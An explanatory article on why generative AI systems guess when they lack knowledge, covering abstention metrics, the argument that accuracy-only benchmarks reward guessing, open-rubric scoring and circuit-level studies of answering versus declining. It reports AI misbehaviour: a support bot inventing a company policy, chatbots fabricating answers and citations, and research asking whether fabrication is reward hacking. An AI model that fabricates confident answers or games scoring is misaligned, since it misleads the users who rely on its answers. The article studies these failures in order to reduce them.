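# Abstention and refusal paths in generative systems: why systems without a way to decline tend to guess

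## What it means for a generative system to decline

Abstention is a response in which a generative AI system withholds a definite answer because it lacks the knowledge or evidence to give one. Most of these systems run on large language models, which are programs that are trained on large amounts of text and write replies a small piece at a time. They are now used in chatbots, search tools and customer service. A language model with no basis for an answer can still write one, and the result usually reads like any other answer.

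Take a company whose staff put questions to an assistant that answers from the company's documents. Such an assistant relies on retrieval, which means fetching documents for the model to answer from. A search step finds passages that resemble the question, the software pastes them into the model's input, and the model writes its reply from them. An employee asks whether unused parental leave carries over into next year. The handbook sets out how much leave there is, but no document covers carrying it over. The assistant could respond in at least six ways:

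- invent an answer: "Yes, up to ten days, if you use them by 31 March."
- hedge: "Companies usually allow some carry-over, so probably yes."
- answer in part: "You get sixteen weeks. I can't find anything about carrying leave over."
- ask a question: "Which country is your contract in?"
- decline: "None of the documents I can search covers this."
- escalate, which means passing the request to a person, a stronger model or another process (here, the human resources department).

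Asking only helps when the answer turns on the missing detail. Here it would put off the problem by one message.

In April 2025, a customer support bot for Cursor, an AI coding tool, gave users an invented answer, as Goldman reported in *A customer support AI went rogue* (2025). Users were being logged out when they switched devices, and those who wrote to support got an email from the bot, signed "Sam", which described the logouts as "expected behavior" under a new login policy. No such policy existed. A cofounder later wrote that the company was investigating a bug that logged users out, so the bot had also explained away a fault that needed fixing.

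Researchers disagree about which of the six responses count as abstention, though every definition includes outright declining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, also count a request for more context. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, include caveated and partial answers. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field, class replies that mix declining with answering as "partial abstention". Under a stricter test, a response counts as abstention only if no definite answer remains once the softening words are removed. "Probably yes" fails because it leaves a yes, which the employee may well plan around. The partial answer passes because it withholds exactly the piece it has no basis for. An abstention rate therefore means little unless the reader knows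 how the researchers counted hedged answers.

### Guesses, fabrications and hallucinations

The reply about ten days is a guess because it gives a definite answer without enough knowledge or evidence to support it. It may happen to be right. It is also a fabrication because it presents invented specifics (ten days, 31 March) as fact. A bare "yes" would have been just as much of a guess, but it would have contained less invented detail.

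OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates guessing with a model that doesn't know someone's birthday and answers "September 10", which has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. To illustrate fabrication, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT said "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude said it was a closed-end fund traded on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek said "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. ChatGPT sensibly began by noting that the meaning of the letters depends on context, but then fabricated an expansion.

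Researchers use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood stated by a model, but the exact definition varies from paper to paper. Kalai and colleagues use it for confident, plausible falsehoods. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* defines it more broadly to include fluent content that is unsupported, incorrect or internally inconsistent. A lucky guess, which is true but unsupported, counts as a hallucination only under the broader definition, so hallucination rates are comparable only if they use the same definition.

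That paper also describes inconsistent answers to a repeated question as a sign that a system is answering without knowledge. OpenAI saw this when it asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Kalai's PhD dissertation and got three different titles, none correct.

### Cannot and should not

A system may also decline a request because it treats the request as harmful or forbidden, whether or not it has the answer. This is called a safety refusal. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) sorts refusals by whether the system cannot answer or should not.

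Refusals based on missing knowledge and refusals based on safety can look alike. To study them, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built matched requests using templates such as "How can I find the phone number for [target]?" A fictional target has no number to find, while a real and sensitive one may have a number that the system ought not to help find. The system can give much the same apology in both cases.

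One way to tell an abstention from a safety refusal is to ask what would change the response. Adding a carry-over rule to the company's documents should end the abstention about parental leave, but adding documents should not affect a safety refusal. Published figures do not always separate the two. Wen and colleagues' survey counts safety refusals as abstention, while Kirichenko and colleagues leave them out. Under the survey's definition, a model's abstention rate can rise because its developer tightened the rules on dangerous requests, even if the way the model handles gaps in its knowledge has not changed.

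### Declining as an output

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. Every step produces a token, and even to stop, the model has to pick a special stop token over all the others. Training also requires a prediction at every step. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes models as "always supposed to give a guess for the next word".

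To a language model, "I don't know" is one more string of tokens, competing with "Yes" and "The answer is". Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measure this competition in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. Before the model has written anything, they take the score of the highest-scoring token that could begin an answer and subtract the score of the highest-scoring token that could begin a phrase such as "Insufficient evidence". If the difference is positive, the model leans towards answering. Because probabilities grow exponentially with scores, a difference of 3 makes the answering token about twenty times as likely as the declining one (e³ ≈ 20), assuming the software samples from the unaltered probabilities.

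So a way to decline must exist among the model's outputs, and it must also be likely enough to win when it should. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, had to supply both. They added a new "I don't know" token to a model's vocabulary. At first it meant nothing, since its internal representation was random. They then continued training on ordinary text with a changed target. Wherever the model's top prediction was wrong, they moved part of the target probability from the correct word to the new token. In their main setup the share moved was

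½ × (1 − probability of the correct word ÷ probability of the top word).

If a model completing "Paris is the capital of" gives "Germany" a probability of 0.6 and "France" 0.3, the share of the training target that moves to the new token is ½ × (1 − 0.3/0.6), or a quarter. If the model already ranks "France" first, the share is zero. The share is capped at one half so that the new token never gets more of the target than the right answer.

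*Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) applies a similar idea to answering from documents. Given a question and some context, the model must produce either a short answer or a marker that means "abstain". It is trained to produce the answer when the context contains enough evidence and the marker when it does not.

In ordinary chatbots, this kind of adjustment happens mostly during post-training, which comes after a model has learned to predict text and shapes how it responds to requests. Developers train the model on example requests paired with good replies, then reward the replies that people or automatic checks prefer. Von Recum and colleagues write that models learn at this stage to refuse requests, either because they lack the ability to fulfil them or because a policy rules them out. This training can affect a model's internal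 workings. When Anthropic examined its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, it found that declining was the default. An internal circuit pushed the model towards "insufficient information" unless it recognised a familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, which suppressed the circuit.

The software around a model can also decline. For instance, when the search step finds nothing relevant, the software can show a fixed message instead of having the model generate a guess.

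### What makes a request unanswerable

A request is unanswerable if a system cannot answer it properly from what it knows or what the user and the search step have given it. Kirichenko and colleagues, whose benchmark tests whether models abstain when they should, group such requests into six kinds. The dog and leopard examples below are theirs, and the film example is from *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026).

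| Reason | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| No known answer | Who will win the World Cup in 2050? | Nothing yet |
| Missing context | My dog's prescription is 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram; how much do I give her? | The dog's weight |
| Unclear intent | When did the film *Casino Royale* come out? | Which film of that name the user means |
| False premise | Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds? | Correcting the premise |
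| Outdated knowledge | Who won last night's match? | A newer source |
| Subjective question | Is it better to live in a city or a village? | The asker's own priorities |

Kirichenko and colleagues warn that the list is not exhaustive and that its categories overlap. It also doesn't fit cases where the model simply lacks the knowledge. A question about a stranger's birthday is well formed and has a definite answer, but the model never learned the date. Wen and colleagues, and later Itai and colleagues, put gaps in the model's knowledge in a separate category from faults in the request. The distinction matters because knowledge gaps differ between models. One model should decline a question that another can answer, and the first can answer it too once retrieval supplies the right page. Larger models do not always find their limits more easily. In OpenAI's example, a small model that knows no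 Māori can simply decline a question in the language, while a model that knows a little has to estimate how reliable its answer would be.

The parental-leave question could fall under several of these headings. If human resources has a rule that nobody uploaded, the assistant lacks context. If the company never settled the matter, there is no known answer. If the employee had asked how many days the carry-over rule allows, the question might have rested on a false premise. The assistant cannot tell from its documents which case applies, so it has good reason to reply "none of the documents I can search covers this" rather than guess again by saying "the company has no such rule".

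### Counting answers and abstentions

Suppose the assistant receives 1,000 requests in a month, answers 800 and declines 200. Users keep, or reviewers approve, 640 of the answers.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: share of all requests answered | 800 ÷ 1,000 | 80% |
| Abstention rate: share of all requests declined | 200 ÷ 1,000 | 20% |
| Acceptance rate: share of delivered answers kept or approved | 640 ÷ 800 | 80% |
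| Accepted yield: accepted answers as a share of all requests | 640 ÷ 1,000 | 64% |
| Selective risk: share of delivered answers that are wrong | wrong answers ÷ 800 | unknown |

Coverage and the acceptance rate have different denominators, and both are 80% here only by coincidence. Their product is the accepted yield. The two terms are easy to confuse when reading the research, because Wen and colleagues list "acceptance rate" as another name for coverage.

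Coverage and selective risk predate chatbots. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines both for image classifiers and similar systems, pairing a classifier with a second function that decides whether to let each prediction through. For language models, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) defines coverage as (C + E)/N and selective risk as E/(C + E), where N is the number of questions, C the number of correct answers and E the number of errors. A system that always declines makes no errors, but its coverage is zero and its selective risk is undefined, so neither number is very informative alone. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares systems by their risk at the same coverage, because a system could otherwise look accurate by answering only the easy questions.

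Systems usually trade coverage against selective risk with a confidence threshold, answering when their estimated probability of being right is above it and declining when it is below. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers selective risk if the system's confidence helps predict whether it is right. For the threshold to reflect the real probability of being right, the system must also be calibrated, meaning that its stated or estimated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence should be correct.

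A false abstention is the error of declining a request the system could have answered correctly. Suppose 50 of the 200 requests the system declined were answerable, as were 700 of the 800 it answered. A quarter of the abstentions were then false. Itai and colleagues instead divide by all the answerable requests, an equally legitimate measure, which gives 50 in 750, or about 7%.

An accepted answer can still be wrong. The 640 accepted answers are those that nobody rejected, and an employee who asks about a policy usually can't spot an invented one. Suppose an audit of all 800 answers finds that 90 of the 640 accepted answers were wrong and 90 of the 160 rejected answers were correct. Then 640 answers were right, so accuracy equals the acceptance rate of 80%, even though users took 90 false answers as true. Without the audit, the counts in the table are compatible with any selective risk from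 0 to 100%. The counts would look better if the assistant guessed at the 200 requests it now declines, because coverage would rise, and so would accepted yield if users accepted any of the guesses.

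## Why scoring by accuracy rewards guessing

Developers usually compare language models by accuracy, the share of test questions a model gets right. A model that guesses instead of declining to answer loses nothing by this measure and sometimes gains a point. Kalai and colleagues use this fact to help explain hallucination. They argue that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, produces errors even when the text contains none, and that accuracy scores then give developers a reason not to remove them. *Nature* published their paper in April 2026, after OpenAI released a first version in September 2025. Three of the four authors work, or have worked, at OpenAI.

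### Errors from pretraining

In 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. To explain answers like these, the researchers compare writing valid text with recognising it.

Picture every plausible text a model might write, sorted into valid texts and errors. Let V be the number of valid texts and E the number of errors. The model gives each text a probability, and its error rate is the total probability of the errors. Now consider a sorting task. Half of its examples come from the source of the training text, which by assumption contains no errors, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do this sorting: accept a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and reject it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues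 prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ.

Here δ is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the source give to the accepted texts. When V/E and δ are small, the model writes errors at least about twice as often as it misclassifies examples.

The proof treats the two kinds of sorting mistake separately. Each error that the model wrongly accepts adds 1/(2E) to the misclassification rate, because errors make up half the examples. But the model writes that error with a probability above 1/E, more than twice as much. The other mistake is to reject valid texts. If the source gives these texts a total probability of q, they add q/2 to the misclassification rate. The model must also give all rejected texts, valid or not, a total probability of about q, to within δ. Valid texts can account for at most V/E of this total, since there are V of them and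 none gets more than 1/E. The rest, at least q − V/E − δ, must go to errors.

A birthday example shows how tight the bound is. Suppose a model has never seen a person's birthday, cannot abstain, and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the model rejects them all. It correctly rejects the wrong dates but also rejects the true one, so its misclassification rate is one half. The bound is then 2 × ½ − 1/364 − 0, or 99.73%. The true error rate is 364/365, also 99.73%.

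The bound is weak when δ is large, so the argument needs a reason to expect δ to be small. Pretraining penalises a model for giving low probability to the text that occurs. If the model put too much or too little probability on the accepted texts as a group, scaling that group's probability up or down would reduce the penalty. δ should therefore be small once training has settled at a minimum. This is a weak form of calibration, and the 2025 version reprints a chart in which the pretrained GPT-4 is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

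A large δ also allows a program to avoid errors. For example, a program could look up a fixed list of questions in a database, do sums with a calculator and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would make no errors, but its δ would be large because it would be a very poor model of how people write. OpenAI's 2025 version concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, meaning models straight out of pretraining.

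### Facts that appear only once

Some facts follow no pattern, so the only way to know them is to have seen them. For these, Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate by counting. In their simplified setting each question has one right answer, drawn at random and independently of all the others, and each of N training examples either gives that answer or abstains. Let s be the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by N. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

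error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for a birthday).

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" states that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This leaves out the formula's correction terms, which can be large. With δ, the miscalibration term, set to zero, the full formula gives a lower bound of only about 8% for a million training examples and about 18% for a hundred million.

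The share of facts that appear only once in the training data estimates how often the model will meet a question whose answer it has never seen. The estimator goes back to Alan Turing. Someone recording animals in a forest can use it to estimate the chance that the next one belongs to a new species, from the share of sightings whose species has turned up only once. The proof, which Kalai and colleagues give in a supplement, relies on the fact that an answer absent from the training data cannot have influenced the model. One can therefore imagine drawing that answer after training has finished, and no sorting rule can then beat chance. A simple learner that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses evenly among the rest comes close to the bound, so there is little room to improve it.

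The setting assumes error-free data, a single way of writing each fact, and the same mix of questions in training and in use. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where these assumptions fail. The setting also assumes that facts have no pattern. Where facts do have patterns, a model should make fewer errors, because it can sometimes infer a fact it has never seen.

Models also make errors for reasons other than rarity. They are notorious for fabricating references, even though books and articles are mentioned many times on web pages and in other people's reference lists. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. DeepSeek-V3 also failed to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", answering 2 or 3 in ten trials, although no fact was missing. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter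 and got it right.

### Abstaining never maximises accuracy

Post-training could teach a model to decline questions like the one about Kalai's birthday. Under right-or-wrong scoring, though, this lowers the model's expected score. The proof takes a few lines. A correct response earns 1, and everything else, including "I don't know", earns 0. If the model thinks a response has a probability p of being correct, the expected score for giving it is

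1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p,

and the expected score for abstaining is 0. Suppose there are n plausible answers, at least one of which is correct. Their probabilities add up to at least 1, so the likeliest answer has a probability of at least 1/n. That is more than zero, and so giving this answer beats abstaining, however unsure the model is.

The proof holds only if every question has a correct answer other than an abstention. Some tests deliberately include questions that don't. One benchmark for social bias describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb, and the correct answer is that one can't know.

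The incentive to guess varies widely between questions. A blind guess earns an average of 0.25 points on a four-option question but less than 0.003 on a question about someone's birthday. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, therefore treats the argument as strict for multiple choice and weaker for open questions, where guessing helps only if the model has some idea of the answer.

Even a weak hunch about the answers can change how models rank on accuracy. Kalai and colleagues tested two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They first asked the questions alone, then added an instruction to always make a best guess.

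| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, always guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, always guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On plain questions, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but makes more than three times as many errors. When both models are told to guess, GPT-5-mini scores slightly higher, so its lower accuracy on plain questions came from declining to answer rather than from weaker knowledge. Telling GPT-5-mini to guess improved its accuracy by 5.8 points but raised its share of wrong answers by 55.9 points, which is nearly ten new errors for each new correct answer.

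### How a penalty changes the best choice

Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs L points, while a correct one still earns 1 and an abstention 0. An answer with a probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L. Answering beats abstaining when

p − (1 − p)L > 0, so p(1 + L) > L, so p > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold that the scoring rule implies. The table gives this threshold for the penalties that Kalai and colleagues use, along with the expected score for an answer that is 80% likely to be right.

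| Penalty L | Threshold L/(1 + L) | Expected score at 80% | Best choice at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | Answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.8 − 1.8 = −1.0 | Decline |

The 2025 version pairs the threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2. This is a misprint, since its own formula for the penalty, t/(1 − t) for a threshold t, gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.

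Examiners can get the same effect without negative marks by giving 1 for a correct answer, t for abstaining and 0 for an error. Answering then has an expected score of p, so it beats abstaining exactly when p is above t. Some human exams work along these lines, and the 2025 version lists India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine, and earlier forms of the American SAT and GRE.

No single value of L suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing an acronym's expansion does less harm than inventing a lift's capacity limit, and that overstating a capacity limit is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student study. OpenAI's specification for its models ranks a correct answer above abstaining and abstaining above a wrong answer, but gives no numbers. Any penalty greater than zero fits that ranking, so the threshold could be 1% or 99%.

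### Ten influential benchmarks

To find out how common right-or-wrong scoring is, Kalai and colleagues looked at four leaderboards in June 2025: Stanford's HELM Capabilities, the Open LLM Leaderboard, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine of the ten benchmarks these covered gave no credit for "I don't know".

| How the benchmark scores | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | None |
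| Multiple choice or a match with a reference answer | BIG-Bench Hard, Humanity's Last Exam | None |
| Match with a reference answer | Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | None |
| Automatic checks on the output | IFEval, SWE-bench | None |
| A language model's grade out of 10 | WildBench | Partial |

Even WildBench, the exception, may favour guessing. It gives a score of 3 or 4 to a response that does not meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations, so an honest "I don't know" could score below a fabrication. Several of the other benchmarks use language models to judge whether an answer matches the reference, and these judges sometimes accept long wrong answers, which slightly increases the reward for bluffing.

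The team chose leaderboards for their influence, so nine in ten is not an estimate for benchmarks in general. The wider HELM collection, for example, includes tests that credit abstaining. The review is also dated, since the Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025. Still, companies reported these scores in their announcements, and Google and OpenAI both published results on several of the ten.

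Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a separate hallucination test would not be enough, because a model that stops guessing would still lose points on nearly every benchmark that its developer reports. The 2025 version of their paper contrasts guessing with the overuse of "Certainly" at the start of a reply, a harmless habit that one dedicated test can fix because dropping the word doesn't lower a model's other scores. They therefore want to change how the main benchmarks are scored.

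### Stating the penalty in the question

They propose the "open rubric", a question that comes with its scoring rule. For a penalty of 1, the question might include the instruction that correct answers earn 1 and incorrect answers −1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. With a closed rubric, which leaves the rule out, a model that often abstains may score best under one penalty and a model that usually guesses may score best under another. With an open rubric, one model can in principle score best under every penalty, by guessing when errors carry no penalty and abstaining when the penalty is high.

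The *Nature* paper tests whether this would encourage developers to adopt a simple consistency check that reduces hallucination. A model answers the question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the software returns the first answer. Otherwise it returns "I don't know". The team ran all 4,326 SimpleQA questions through four leading models of early 2026, with and without the check. (The paper names one of them as GPT-5, but the notes to the published code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, list GPT-5.2.) Each cell below gives the average score without the check and then with it.

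| Model | Accuracy, plain question | Penalty of 1, unstated | Accuracy, instruction to always guess | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

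The check lowers every model's accuracy. One can reconstruct its effect on Gemini 3 Pro, because a score with a penalty of 1 is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. Wrong answers fell from about 28% of all questions to about 9%, and correct ones from 71% to 61%. The check withheld roughly 19 wrong answers for every 10 correct ones, so about a third of the new abstentions replaced correct answers. That trade is worth making whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half a point, but accuracy sets that penalty at zero.

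The second column of scores complicates the case for open rubrics, because the check also helps when the penalty applies but the question doesn't mention it. For GPT-5 and Grok 4, it helps more than when the question states the penalty. The penalty itself therefore reverses the incentive, whether or not it is stated. Stating it has a separate effect, since even without the check, Grok 4's score rises from 0.02 to 0.22 when the model is told the rule. The gains in the "always guess" column don't come from the check, which could not have raised accuracy by withholding answers. For that column, the team replaced the check with a step in which the model picks the better of its two answers.

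At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the question stated the penalty. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, though not nearly enough.

### Whether models follow a stated rule

*Nature* does not appear to have published a formal reply to the paper, but later work tests parts of it. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tried the same wording on smaller open models. The main set was twelve checkpoints, or saved versions, from three stages of post-training in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each question included an instruction to abstain if the probability of being correct was below a given level, and stated the credit for abstaining.

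Changing the prompt's wording affected abstention far more than changing the threshold did. With a threshold of 0.75, the checkpoints abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", abstention rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, the opposite of what the rule requires. Checkpoints sometimes contradicted themselves, declining a question at one threshold but answering it at a stricter one. The worst checkpoint did this on 40% of questions.

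A model might fail like this because it can't estimate its own chance of being right. Moon tested this with a prompt that showed a checkpoint its own earlier answer, stated the probability that it was correct, repeated the rule, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the average score was 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two faced questions in the ordinary way, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed their abstention rates by only about three points.

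None of this applies directly to the strongest models. The four in the *Nature* experiment did respond to the stated stakes, and Moon's largest models had 32 billion parameters. In an earlier study that Moon summarises, large models also abstained more as the threshold rose, but GPT-4o still declined 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. An open rubric rewards a model for answering only when it is likely enough to be right, but the model may be unable to judge that likelihood. A benchmark that reported only the abstention rate would not reveal this problem, because the single added line would make Moon's checkpoints look very cautious.

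### Accuracy and restraint on a current leaderboard

One prominent test already charges for errors. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* comes from a company that compares models independently, and it asks for factual recall in areas such as law, health and software engineering. It reports three measures:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The net score rewards correct answers, subtracts wrong ones and ignores refusals to answer. It runs from −100 to 100, and equal numbers of correct and wrong answers give 0. The penalty is thus L = 1.
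- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, which includes partial answers and questions it declined.

In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting had the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. But Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, was next at 8%.

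Fable got 79% of the questions right and had a net score of 67, so it got about 12% wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it did not get right, was therefore about 57% (rounding allows anything from 51% to 63%). Although Fable showed the most knowledge on this test, it still gave a wrong answer more often than not when it lacked the right one. It has the highest net score because it lacked the right answer to few questions.

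A low hallucination rate doesn't guarantee reliable answers either, because it covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly. A model that gets 20% of questions right and 3% wrong, and declines the other 77%, would have a hallucination rate of 3 in 80, or about 4%. But 3 in every 23 of its answers would be wrong, a selective risk of 13%. Leaving partial answers aside, Fable's selective risk is 12 in 91, which is also 13%, though Fable would have answered about four times as many questions.

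The ranking also depends on the penalty. At L = 9, Fable's answers would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, worse than declining everything, although a model told about the higher penalty might answer fewer questions. A net score of 67 is still a big advance. Ravikumar notes that only three of 36 models scored above zero when the test came out in 2025. The current version is harder because Artificial Analysis has removed questions that had become too easy.

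### How much the incentive explains

People who use chatbots rarely say how serious a mistake would be. Kalai and colleagues concede this and accept that it makes closed rubrics closer to ordinary use. A model that scored perfectly on open rubrics could still misjudge the stakes when an employee asks about parental leave without stating them. A company can put a threshold in the standing instructions that its software sends with every question, but someone has to choose that threshold, and Moon's results suggest that it would have little effect on some models.

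The division into right, wrong and abstain is coarse, as the paper also acknowledges. It has no category for tentative answers such as "I would guess", and it treats a date that is wrong by a day the same as one that is wrong by a century. It works best for single facts. Unless the scorer counts sentences separately, a biography with one false sentence counts as an error, just like one that is false throughout. The best reply to the parental-leave question gave the length of the leave but withheld the carry-over rule, and a three-way grader would have to put that whole reply in one category.

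A more basic problem is that showing that guessing raises a model's score does not show that the model guesses for that reason. The *Nature* experiment varied prompts and scoring, but not training. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) observes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and incentives as causes but do not separate them experimentally. Naboulsi gave open models at different stages of training 900 questions, a third of which had no genuine source to cite. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in post-trained models but not in base models, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points.

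That looks like the effect of rewarding models for seeming well sourced. However, Naboulsi had also predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it did not. Models that have learned to follow instructions may instead supply citations because the prompt asks for them. To settle the question, Naboulsi writes, researchers would have to change the reward during training and see whether fabrication changes with it.

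Some models also decline far more often than accuracy scores would favour. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions and came second to an older model as a result, but OpenAI released it anyway. Google likewise released two Gemini 4 models that seldom give a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Developers evidently care about things other than accuracy. The proof shows that right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing, but this incentive is one pressure among several, and nobody has measured how much it contributes.

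Ravikumar calls changing the benchmarks necessary but not sufficient. Leaderboards influence which finished models look best, but they affect what a model learns only where developers also train on the benchmark's questions, as they do with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. That training rewards a correct number but not "I don't know."

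## Why trained models answer when they should decline

Models often answer a question even when they contain information indicating that it has no proper answer. Most of the evidence favors this explanation over the alternative, that nothing inside the model distinguishes unanswerable questions from others. Some kinds of post-training make the problem worse.

### The margin between answering and declining

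Nguyen and colleagues measured the gap between a model's top answering score and its top declining score. This gap, which they call the commit-abstain margin, is positive when the model favours answering. They put 3,000 questions to ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some of the questions had no known answer. Others came with passages, which in the unanswerable cases lacked a fact needed to answer. The sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or declined in 97.6% of cases.

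The researchers report how well the margin separates the two groups of questions as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. Chance would score 0.5 and perfect separation would score 1. The mean was 0.811, and the lowest score for any combination of model and question set was 0.640.

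AUROC measures only how well a model ranks questions, so a model can score well even when its cut-off is in the wrong place. On average, the margin still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model. The models also favoured declining on 32% of the answerable test questions. A stricter cut-off would catch more unanswerable questions but also cause more false abstentions.

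### An early push and a late correction

A language model computes its scores in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between words, and a block that transforms the result. Every component adds its output to a running total, so we can split the margin into one contribution per component.

To find the relevant components, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each one and tuned all the gates together until the margin rose on answerable questions and fell on unanswerable ones. They then pushed every gate to close in one run and to open in another. Most gates moved in the direction they were pushed. Components whose gates stayed open despite the push to close promote answering, and those whose gates stayed closed despite the push to open promote abstention. The researchers call the two groups the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which makes up about 5% of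 a typical model's components.

Components that promote answering tend to come earlier than those that promote abstention. In every model, the first two thirds of the layers contained more than twice as many answer-promoting components as abstention-promoting ones. Even on questions that a model rightly declined, contributions favoured answering until about 80% of the way through the layers, then turned sharply towards declining. On questions that it wrongly answered, the turn came later and was too weak to prevent an answer.

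The dials show only how a component's contribution differs between answerable and unanswerable questions, so the team also tested the labels directly. Multiplying the output of the abstention-promoting components by up to three cut unsupported answers from 29.6% to 19.7% of unanswerable questions, but raised false abstention from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even multiplying it by 1,000 did not bring unsupported answers close to zero, whereas strongly amplifying the answer-promoting components nearly eliminated false abstention.

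Removing the answer-promoting components unexpectedly made models decline less often, with 31.7% of questions flipping from declining to answering and only 3.4% flipping the other way. The mean AUROC also fell by 0.17. These components evidently carry much of the information that separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones, as well as promoting answers.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict from the circuit's contributions whether a question was answerable. It was right on 81.4% of held-out questions, 12.2 points better than the sign of the margin. A similar network trained on randomly chosen components averaged about 69%, no better than the margin. An existing detector that uses a model's full activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) averaged 79%, so the circuit is a good source of the signal but not the only one.

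Most of the network's improvement came from answering more of the answerable questions rather than from guessing less. False abstention fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. If half the test questions were answerable, which fits the published figures, unsupported answers fell only from about 30% to 25%.

The ten models are small, and the method needs access to a model's internals. Two larger open models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, gained 6.3 points on average. The study also leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions, such as one about a stranger's birthday that the model never learned.

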